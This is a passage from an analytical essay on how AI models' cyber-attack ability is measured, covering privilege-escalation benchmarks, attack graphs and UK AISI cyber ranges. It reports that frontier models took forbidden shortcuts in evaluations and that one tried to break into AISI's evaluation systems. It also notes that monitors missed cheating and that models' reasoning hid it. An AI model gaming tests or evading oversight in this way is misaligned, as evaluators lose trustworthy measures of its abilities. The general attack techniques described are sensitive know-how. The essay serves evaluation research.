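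Retries also add to the risk of being stopped. The model that completed a 32-step attack 92% of the time with two attempts per step would complete it 66% of the time if each attempt carried a 1% risk. If each attempt took ten commands and each command carried that risk, the rate would fall to 3%.

Applying the same risk to every action and every organisation is a simplification. Reading a file is usually less likely to be noticed than guessing passwords, and some organisations hardly monitor their networks at all. Suppose half of them never stop an attack and the other half have a 2% chance of stopping it at each action, which keeps the average at 1%. After 60 actions, the attacker is still active in 65% of cases, compared with 55% under a uniform 1% risk. After 600, the attacker is still active in 50% of cases, compared with 0.2%. The average detection rate is a poor guide to long attacks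 because nearly all the successful ones are against organisations with weak monitoring.

### Attack graphs

Real networks mix parallel flaws with chains, and some weaknesses are useful only in combination. Neither formula covers a system where a harmless-looking password on one computer gives access to an account on another. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) argues that checking for isolated vulnerabilities is not enough to evaluate a network's security. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik) describes combinations of exploits as the typical way into a network.

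Researchers represent such combinations as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "ordinary account on the web server", and each arrow is an action that moves the attacker from one state to another. Any route from the starting point to the goal is called an attack path. Parallel flaws appear as several arrows to the same goal, a chain as arrows joined end to end, and a decoy as a branch that never reaches the goal.

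Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche described an early form of attack graph, called a privilege graph, in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996). It records how someone with one set of rights could gain another. Phillips and Swiler introduced the term "attack graph" in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). Their method combines a list of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Each arrow in the graph has a weight, such as a probability of success or an amount of effort, which depends on both the network and the attacker. In these terms, an AI model is an attacker profile, and a single-flaw benchmark measures the weights of a few arrows for that attacker.

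Phillips and Swiler proposed estimating the probabilities from expert opinion, attack statistics and experiments. They suggested that the experiments include test systems on the internet that outsiders could try to break into, an idea close to today's benchmarks. If the probabilities are independent, standard methods for finding the shortest route on a map can find the attack path most likely to succeed.

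*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) shows how the risks from several flaws combine, using the example of an attacker on the internet who wants to control a company's database. The attacker can exploit the web server with probability 0.2 and, from there, the database with probability 0.6, so the probability of controlling the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Adding the employees' desktop computers opens a second route. An attacker who tricks an employee into opening a malicious web page controls a desktop with probability 0.74 and can attack the database from there. With both routes available, the probability of controlling the database rises to 0.47.

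Treating the two routes as independent gives 0.51, which is too high because both routes end with the same database exploit, and an attacker who can't make it work from the web server probably can't make it work from a desktop either. The better method is to calculate the chance of getting at least one foothold, about 0.78, and multiply it by 0.6 once. The error is small here but grows with the number of routes. An attacker who already held ten footholds next to the database would still have a 60% chance, but the formula for independent flaws would give more than 99.9%.

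In the same example, fixing the desktops would cut the risk to the database from 0.47 to 0.12, while fixing the web server would cut it only to 0.43. A benchmark that measured a model's skill against the web server, however precisely, would therefore be little help in estimating the danger to this database. The probabilities are also rough, because Singhal and Ou convert three grades of technical difficulty into 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the user of their method supplies the figures for employees' behaviour.

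More realistic calculations quickly become difficult. Graphs that list every possible state of a network grow exponentially with the number of vulnerabilities and computers, according to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016). Later methods use more compact graphs but still have trouble with overlapping paths. *FASHION* (2019) keeps the usual assumption that exploits are independent because accounting for correlation makes the problem much harder, but it acknowledges that the assumption may be false.

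### An attacker who doesn't turn back

Extra flaws can slow an attacker down. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche studied a real network with more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. Every day for 13 months, their software looked for 13 common types of flaw and rebuilt the network's privilege graph. They then calculated the average effort an ordinary user would need to gain administrator rights. In their formula, the chance that an attack step succeeds within effort *e* is 1 − exp(−λ*e*), where λ is the step's success rate, so the average effort for that step is 1/λ.

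Ortalo and colleagues compared an attacker who remembers every untried option with one who picks a path and never turns back. Suppose the only route has two steps that take an average effort of 10 each, for a total of 20. A new flaw then opens a second route whose first step also takes 10 but whose second takes 1,000. By their formulas, the first attacker's average effort falls slightly, to 19.8, while the second's rises to 510 because that attacker chooses the harder route half the time and stays on it. They saw the same pattern in a real network, where one new flaw made the calculated effort fall for one type of attacker and rise for the other.

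AI models can behave like the attacker who doesn't turn back. In one of Happe and colleagues' runs, GPT-4-Turbo altered a scheduled job to grant administrator rights the next time it ran. The model tried to use those rights too early, failed, and spent its last 35 steps on harmless system files. It never checked again, although the job ran every minute. On a machine with more flaws, it would also have had more places to get stuck.

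Ortalo and colleagues found that extra paths always help an attacker with a good memory, partly because their formula counts each unit of effort towards every available attack at once. An AI with a limited number of steps has to choose between attacks. They also call their success rates "rather arbitrary", and they did not expect to check the results directly because real attacks were too rare.

### What a single-flaw benchmark can supply

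Each of these calculations needs several inputs, and a single-flaw benchmark can measure only some of them.

| Input | Can a single-flaw benchmark supply it? |
|---|---|
| Chance of exploiting each class of flaw | Yes, for the classes it includes |
| Number of steps to success | Yes, for a machine with few distractions |
| Whether failures come from bad luck or missing ability | Yes, if the model attempts each machine many times |
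| Whether success on one flaw goes with success on another on the same machine | No, this takes machines with several flaws |
| How common each flaw is, and which flaws occur together | No, this takes a survey of real systems |
| Number of false leads and traps | No, this takes a survey of real systems |
| Chance of being stopped per action | No, this takes a test with active defences |
| Chance of success at other stages, such as moving between computers | No, this takes tests of those stages |

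Correlation between flaws would be fairly easy to measure. An evaluator could take two flaws that a model exploits 50% and 40% of the time on separate machines, put both on one machine, and double the step limit so that the model has as much time for each flaw as before. If the flaws were independent, the model would succeed 70% of the time. A rate near 50% would mean that the second flaw adds almost nothing, and a lower rate would mean that it distracts the model. Reliably telling 70% from 50% would take about 45 runs, far more than any evaluation in Happe and Cito's review reported.

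## Experiments on single machines

Researchers have tested several generations of models on the 12-machine benchmark, and the best score without hints has risen from 67% to 100%. Scores depend on test conditions such as hints and step limits. A model can also score well by reproducing a published solution from its training data or by breaking the test's rules.

### The first results

GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest of the four models that Happe and colleagues tested. Its score rose from 33% with a short working memory to 67% with a running summary, and to 83% when it also had hints.

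The summary did not help weaker models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, solved two machines with or without it. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, solved three machines without it and one with it. A scaffold that helps one model can lower another's score, so it is risky to rank models by their scores in a single set-up.

For comparison, one older automated attack tool solved one machine (8%) and another solved two (17%). The professional tester, who could use the internet and any tools, solved nine (75%) in about five minutes each. The tester then retried the other three with hints and solved two. On both, the administrator's password was either trivial or the same as the ordinary account's, so one good guess would have been enough. On the third, the tester found the flaw, a scheduled backup that an attacker can subvert, but could not get the exploit to work. No model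 in the study solved that machine either.

Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to that of human testers, but they compared it with only one tester, who had very little time. Another ten minutes per machine might have changed the result. Few studies offer a better comparison. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, found that about 12% of studies compared their systems with people.

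### How the models failed

On the machines with exposed passwords or keys, models often failed even after finding the credentials they needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo displayed a file containing the administrator's password several times and even searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. In other runs, models read private keys but did not use them. Models also found passwords for services such as databases but did not test whether the administrator used the same password, a check human testers commonly make.

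Scheduled tasks caused a different problem because the attacker has to change something, wait for the computer to run the task, and then come back to use the result. Models rarely looked at scheduled tasks without a hint, and those that did often failed to come back. One of the successes looks partly like luck. GPT-4-Turbo altered the task at step 27, spent the next 30 steps looking for other tasks, and came across the result at step 58 during a routine search. Happe and colleagues could not tell whether it had remembered its earlier change.

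Models also kept running nearly identical commands, retrying the same passwords and ignoring error messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept requesting administrator rights after the computer's output showed that its account could not have them. The professional tester ran only 12 commands in five minutes when stuck, while GPT-4-Turbo produced a new one about every 1.5 seconds.

Some long searches came from inexperience. A standard Linux installation includes several programs that run with administrator rights and are harmless. The tester recognized these from many other systems and so skipped them, but GPT-4-Turbo tried to exploit each one, as did novice human testers.

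Probst and colleagues saw similar failures in slightly newer models. On one machine, the exploitable program appeared in every model's output, but the models pursued familiar harmless ones. Without a hint, no model solved any of the three machines with a password in a settings file, a password in the command history or a stored key. Probst and colleagues conclude that finding the flaw, not exploiting it, is the main obstacle. The evidence for this is weaker for small models, which found the flaw on 7 of the 12 machines but then ignored it or failed to exploit it.

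If finding the flaw is the harder part, single-flaw machines probably make models look better than they would on a cluttered server.

### How much twelve machines can show

The first study reported one run per machine for each set-up. For a score of 4 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying success rates that fit the result) runs from about 10% to 65%. The interval is 35% to 90% for 8 out of 12, and 43% to 95% for the tester's 9 out of 12. These results cannot show whether the tester or GPT-4-Turbo with its summary was better.

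Comparing results machine by machine helps a little. With the summary, GPT-4-Turbo solved the four machines it had solved without it, plus four more. If the summary made no difference and each of those four extra machines was equally likely to be solved only with it or only without it, all four would favour the same set-up one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). The improvement is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

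Counting only the best of several runs also hides how often a model fails. In one of Probst and colleagues' set-ups, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, solved 8 of the 12 machines at least once in three runs, but fewer than half of its individual attempts succeeded.

Normann and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on single runs or the best of a few. In their own tests, Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model from Anthropic, succeeded in all 120 runs, ten on each of 12 machines. This gives an interval of about 97% to 100% for its success rate on these machines. For other kinds of misconfiguration, the evidence is only 12 successes out of 12, and the interval starts at about 74%. Even that interval assumes that the 12 flaws are a random sample of misconfigurations, which they are not. Repeating the runs guards against luck in individual attempts but does not test the model on flaws outside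 the benchmark.

### Scores in 2026

Normann and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2026, without hints.

| Model | Success within 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved the scheduled-backup machine in all ten attempts, whereas the professional and every model in the first study had failed to solve it. The step counts are not directly comparable with the older ones, because a model in this study could run several commands in one step.

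Normann and colleagues trained their own model, PrivEsc-LLM, starting from the small Qwen3 4B. It runs on a single consumer graphics card. Training it cost an estimated $121, and each successful attack cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. Doing well on these 12 machines therefore no longer requires one of the largest models or the money to use one.

PrivEsc-LLM's score of 93.3%, however, combines success in every run on 11 of the machines with success in only 2 of 10 runs on the last, the one with the privileged group. That was the only class of flaw that Normann and colleagues had deliberately kept out of its training. The model recognised the weakness each time but usually could not complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training, succeeded on that machine in all 10 runs. Despite its higher score, PrivEsc-LLM might therefore be a weaker attacker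 than Gemma against an organisation whose computers had mostly unfamiliar flaws.

The ranking also changes with the step limit. Within five steps, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%. The wording of the instructions affects scores as well. Qwen3 4B scored 42% with detailed instructions and 22% with minimal ones, while PrivEsc-LLM's score varied by less than four points across three versions of the instructions.

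The best models now solve nearly everything in the benchmark, so it is useful mainly as a threshold test. A pass shows only that a model can exploit well-known misconfigurations on an undefended computer, and a cheap model running on a home computer can do that too.

Scores on harder isolated tasks are rising too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models substantially exceeded that trend.

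### Hints

Hints are the best-studied change to a single target.

| Set-up | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one run | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, short memory, one run | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, running summary, one run | 67% | 83% |
| Professional tester, retrying failures with hints | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, best of three | 42% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best of three | 8% | 17% |
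| Llama 3.1 8B with five added techniques, best of three | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with five added techniques, best of three | 25% | 83% |

The five techniques, which come from Probst and colleagues' scaffold, include looking up reference material on attacks and making the model analyse each result before it acts. Neither the techniques nor the hints did much alone for Llama 3.1 8B, but together they raised its score from 8% to 67%. The hints showed the model where to look, and the scaffold helped it act on what it found. Adding only the analysis step to the hints raised the score from 17% to 50%.

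Probst and colleagues argue that hints are realistic because scanning tools give attackers similar information. Happe and colleagues tested a version of this claim by having GPT-4-Turbo turn a scanning tool's output into three suggestions. The model then solved five machines, compared with four without help and eight with the designers' hints. The designers' hints work better partly because they are always about the right flaw. A real attacker with a checklist would also have to try the entries that don't work.

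Happe and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues that found a much larger effect. GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly documented software flaws when it had a detailed description of each flaw, but only 7% without one. Fang and colleagues did not publish their code or prompts, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test.

Which figure is closer to reality depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who sees that a company runs an outdated program can look up the program's published flaws and so starts with something like the description, but has nothing to look up for scripts the company wrote itself. The 87% also leaves out the work of deciding which of many published descriptions applies to the target. Evaluators should therefore report both scores and say which situation each one represents.

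Hints can also mislead. In Probst and colleagues' study, one hint mentioned a periodic backup script, and all the models looked for a file literally named "backup". Another warned of "bad" programs that an ordinary account could run with administrator rights. Llama 3.1 8B found the right program but refused to exploit it, because it took the hint as advice not to trust it.

### More steps and more memory

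Normann and colleagues recorded the step at which each run succeeded, so their data show how much a longer limit helps. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 steps and in 92.5% within 60, so a 20-step test would have made a slow model look incapable. But on the machine with a class of flaw absent from PrivEsc-LLM's training, tripling the limit raised that model's successes only from two to three out of ten. Extra steps are much more helpful to a model that needs more time than to one that lacks the necessary knowledge.

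The first study gave GPT-4-Turbo a much larger working memory and doubled its step limit at the same time, so either or both changes could have caused the improvement. The memory probably mattered more, because only one of the eight successes came after step 60. Only one run used more than about 20,000 of the 128,000 available tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the memory did not need to be that large.

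Tests on single machines may understate how much a large token budget helps. The token budget is the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attacking models kept improving as the budget grew by factors of ten.

### Decoys, several flaws and no flaws

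*AgentTrap* (2026) directly tested decoys, using a web application with a real part and a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a worthwhile target. The honeypot adapted its replies to what the attacker did. Eight AI attack systems reached the real target in 95.8% of runs with no defence and in 79.2% with the adaptive honeypot. The adaptive honeypot worked better than a fixed decoy or one that escalated on a set schedule. In 18.8% of runs, it also tricked the attacker into revealing the secret key it used to access its AI model.

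In the earlier calculation about traps, an attacker who could not tell one real target from one trap had a 50% chance of success. These systems did much better, partly because attacking the honeypot did not necessarily end the run. At a company that monitored its decoys, an attacker could reveal itself by attacking one before it reached the real target. The success rate in this experiment therefore probably understates how much decoys help defenders. The experiment also used a web application, and decoys might work differently against an intruder who already has an account on a server. Probst and colleagues suggest planting fake weaknesses on servers to exploit models' tendency to repeat themselves, but they did not test the idea.

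There is much less evidence about machines with several flaws. None of the three studies that used the 12 machines put two of the flaws on one computer, so they cannot show whether a second flaw helps a model or distracts it. The nearest comparison uses GPT-3.5 models. They solved only 2 of the 12 single-flaw machines but had earlier gained control of the training machine, which had many flaws, though Happe and colleagues now describe those successes as occasional. The scaffolds also differed, so this comparison only weakly supports the idea that extra flaws make an attack easier.

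Normann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models on machines with no flaw, or check whether models report nonexistent weaknesses. AISI once ran such a test by accident, when a set-up error left a task with no solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model responded by trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. One incident cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that a model with no legitimate way forward may do more than waste steps.

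### Published solutions in the training data

Because the 12 machines are public, a model could score higher by remembering a detail of the test, such as a password in the build files. This would make the score misleading, since the detail would be useless anywhere else. A model could also score higher because it had learned a general technique for exploiting a kind of misconfiguration. That would not make the score misleading, since the technique would work equally well on a real computer with the same mistake.

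Probst and colleagues play down the danger that models had seen the machines in training, because all their models had the same opportunity to see them and the small ones still scored badly. This shows that exposure does not guarantee success, but large models could still have an advantage because they generally remember more of their training data.

Normann and colleagues offer better evidence for their own model, whose training excluded the benchmark's details. They tested it on newly generated machines with different details, where it succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 93.3% on the benchmark. If the model had relied on memorised details, it should have done much worse on the new machines. The same comparison for Claude Opus 4.7 would show how much of its perfect score reflects transferable skill.

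The risk is probably greater for competition tasks, because players often publish their solutions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used 23 tasks from Cybench, a widely used benchmark. The tasks came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, so recent models could have learned from solutions published since then.

### Shortcuts

A model can also reach the goal in a way the test was not meant to allow. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that models able to run code have many opportunities to do this. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may then appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the task or its surroundings.

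In July 2026, AISI published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each tested in 475 runs of security tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five cheated, which AISI defined as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or expressly forbidden by its rules.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
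| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. They count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so an evaluator cannot correct for cheating by subtracting the same amount from every score.

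Kouremetis and colleagues measured how cheating affected scores by running 22 models on the 23 Cybench tasks and checking every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the runs they examined. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating. In this first condition they also didn't instruct the models not to cheat, so "cheating" is a harsh word for some of what they found.

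The 15-point gap between the two averages exaggerates the models' lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only 8 cleanly. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it had evidently been taking shortcuts on tasks it could solve properly. Across all the models, clean passes rose to about 36% of tasks with an ordinary instruction and 34% with a severe warning. By that measure, shortcuts had raised the average score by roughly six or seven points.

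Shortcuts can hide differences between models. With no instruction about cheating, four models each passed 19 or 20 tasks, but the number they passed without cheating ranged from 8 to 15. Instructions are easy to add and partly solve the problem. The severe warning cut the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

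Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. It ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the paired cases they could measure across general AI benchmarks, apparently on a scale where 1 is full marks. Because a shortcut had already affected the result in these cases, they show how large the inflation can get rather than its usual size.

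If a model takes control of a test machine through a weakness that the designers overlooked, it has shown a skill that is useful in real attacks, because intruders don't have to use the intended route. But if it succeeds by exploiting the testing software, its score is weak evidence of what it could do to a company that has no such software. That behaviour may still matter for safety, since the model has ignored the limits its operators set.

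### Reading the logs

A pass or fail result does not show how the model reached it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely study the logs, which record a model's instructions, its actions and the outcome. Asking the model is a poor substitute, since models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

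Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which a scoring fault hid successes. Some tests count a refusal as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task. This matters particularly in security testing, because an attacker may use a version of the model that does not refuse. Probst and colleagues switched to a modified Llama 3.1 8B for this reason.

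Kirgis and colleagues argue that log reading would still be necessary with better-designed tests, because designers cannot anticipate every shortcut and more capable models will probably find new ones. The results on the 12 machines give another reason to read logs. Without them, we would not know that GPT-4-Turbo may have solved a scheduled-task machine by luck, or that a model displayed the administrator's password and failed to use it. The success might not be repeatable, and a small change to the scaffold could turn the failure into a success.

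Reading logs by hand is slow, and automating it introduces errors. Kouremetis and colleagues used an AI model to check each run, but in trials it missed evidence in logs longer than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the AI model recheck the runs where the two results differed, and had a person review any that still differed.

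## Experiments on simulated company networks

A test on one machine leaves out how an attacker moves between computers. To test this, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines made for attack and defence exercises. On a range, a model has to work out which machines exist, break into one, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it reaches the goal. A password from the second machine may be useless until the model reaches the eighth, so the model has to keep track of what it has learned.

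AISI has tested models on a series of increasingly difficult ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute criticised capture-the-flag tasks as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI wanted its ranges to have varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. It acknowledged that the early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools. Models faced no penalty on them for actions that would set off alerts on a real network.

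Ranges also differ in how much choice they give the attacker. AISI's early ranges contained a planned sequence of weaknesses, so evaluators could count the steps a model completed. Its hardest range has no planted route. That is more like a real network, but nobody has a full list of the ways in, which brings back the scoring problem that led researchers to build single-flaw machines.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

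*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of AISI's ranges.

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between computers and reverse-engineer a program. Privilege escalation on one machine, which the 12-machine benchmark tests, is a small part of the attack. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

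The models used a simple scaffold that let them alternate between reasoning and running commands, and they had a standard set of attack tools. When a model's context window filled up, the scaffold condensed the earlier history so the run could continue.

Each new generation of models outperformed the previous one on the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

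Step counts make the best run on The Last Ones look closer to success than it was. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the model completed only about 43% of the work as measured by expert time. The remaining ten steps would take the expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to around 20 hours.

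### The effect of the token budget

Folkerts and colleagues also varied the token budget and found that each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of a plateau. The operator needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only the money to run the model longer.

On such a curve, a model that averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and gained the full 59% would average 15.6 steps with 100 million. That is a gain of 5.8 steps per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 1.7 per doubling. If each tenfold increase kept adding 5.8 steps, the model would average all 32 steps at around 70 billion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, cost AISI about $2.30 per million tokens, and at that price the run would cost around $160,000. A government could easily afford this, but most criminals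 would look for a cheaper method.

That projection extends far beyond the data and is questionable. Extra tokens let a model try more ideas, check its work and recover from mistakes, but progress should level off at a step that needs a skill the model lacks. Tripling the step limit on the 12-machine benchmark produced both further progress and plateaus.

Token limits also affect how quickly AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that this estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that higher limits changed the models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress, according to its summary. In AISI's hardest range test so far, the median run by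 GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run after about 3% of its tokens, and the model would have scored zero.

A score from a test with a small budget shows how an attacker who gives up early would perform. This may be a fair model of a criminal who spends a few dollars on each of thousands of companies, but it is a poor model of someone who wants the secrets of one particular company.

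### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The best run by any of the previous seven models also reached 22 steps.

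These two figures give a rough idea of where the model failed. If it had the same chance of success at every step, a 30% completion rate over 32 steps would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step. It would then complete about 18 steps on average, and its failed runs would end after about 12. But the overall average was 22 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged nearly 18. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the failures seem to have come later than a constant success rate would predict, which fits the estimate that the later steps take an expert longer. Whether a model can complete the attack depends mostly on a few hard steps, so multiplying an average success rate by itself 32 times would be misleading.

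*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Luck could explain the improvement because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is a stronger sign of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

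AISI concluded from the first Mythos results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had gained access to them. The evidence supports this conclusion well, because The Last Ones is itself a small, weakly defended network. The results do not show how many real networks are as weak as that one, and the missing defences mean that the 30% and 60% success rates may not apply even to networks with the same flaws.

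### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems, reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

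The network has separate Active Directory systems for the company's corporate, management and research parts, and an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated endpoint protection runs on the network. Each model started on a separate attack computer that could reach the network, with no login details for the company's accounts. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research part, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

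AISI tested three OpenAI models, with the following results.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median cost is close to the $159 that the 12-machine study assumed a client pays for an hour of a human tester's time.

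The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The newer models may have abilities the older ones lacked, but the earlier ranges also gave models less reason to do research, because every stage had a planted weakness. A test made of known flaws measures how well a model recognises and exploits them, but it may not show whether the model could find a way into a system where the designers had not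 planted one.

Zero Energy also makes progress look very abrupt, because a run either reaches the goal or doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never reached it. By mid-November, two newer models were reaching it every time. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the average success rate on a set of multi-stage scenarios it ran rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than a jump from never to always. A moderate improvement at each step of a long attack can produce such a jump.

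### How the set-up affected the result

AISI had intended the models to break into Zero Energy's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly from their starting computer. The models therefore began from what AISI calls a position of assumed compromise, much as professionals do in an assumed-breach test. Because the models skipped the initial break-in, the results provide little evidence of how well they could have managed it.

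The mistake weakens the result less than it might seem to. The models still had no login details, whereas many real intruders start with a stolen password. The models also had to get past the internal controls, which were the hardest part of the design. Real attackers exploit misconfigured network equipment too. AISI and its expert reviewers missed the error despite examining the network closely, and ordinary companies, with much larger networks and less time, probably make at least as many such errors. For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strongly and test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

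The absence of human defenders matters more. The endpoint protection was automatic, and there was no security operations centre and no person or AI to investigate alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for even a very small risk of being stopped at each command to add up. The success rate therefore doesn't predict how the model would do against a company with an attentive security team. Many organisations take days to discover an intrusion, though, and 15 hours might be fast enough against them.

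AISI also disabled some protections, including a Windows feature that keeps stored credentials in an isolated part of memory, where an intruder has trouble reading them even after taking over the computer. The feature did not work well on AISI's simulated machines, and disabling it may have opened routes that a well-run company would have closed. The machines' software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The organisations in Verizon's study were also slow to fix known flaws, so the old updates gave the attacker less of an unrealistic advantage than their age suggests.

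Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. Nobody helped them during a run, whereas a human attacker could suggest a new approach when a model got stuck. AISI did not measure how much the models could help such a person. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker could. AISI says that better scaffolding or a larger budget might also improve the results. For these reasons, it regards the findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

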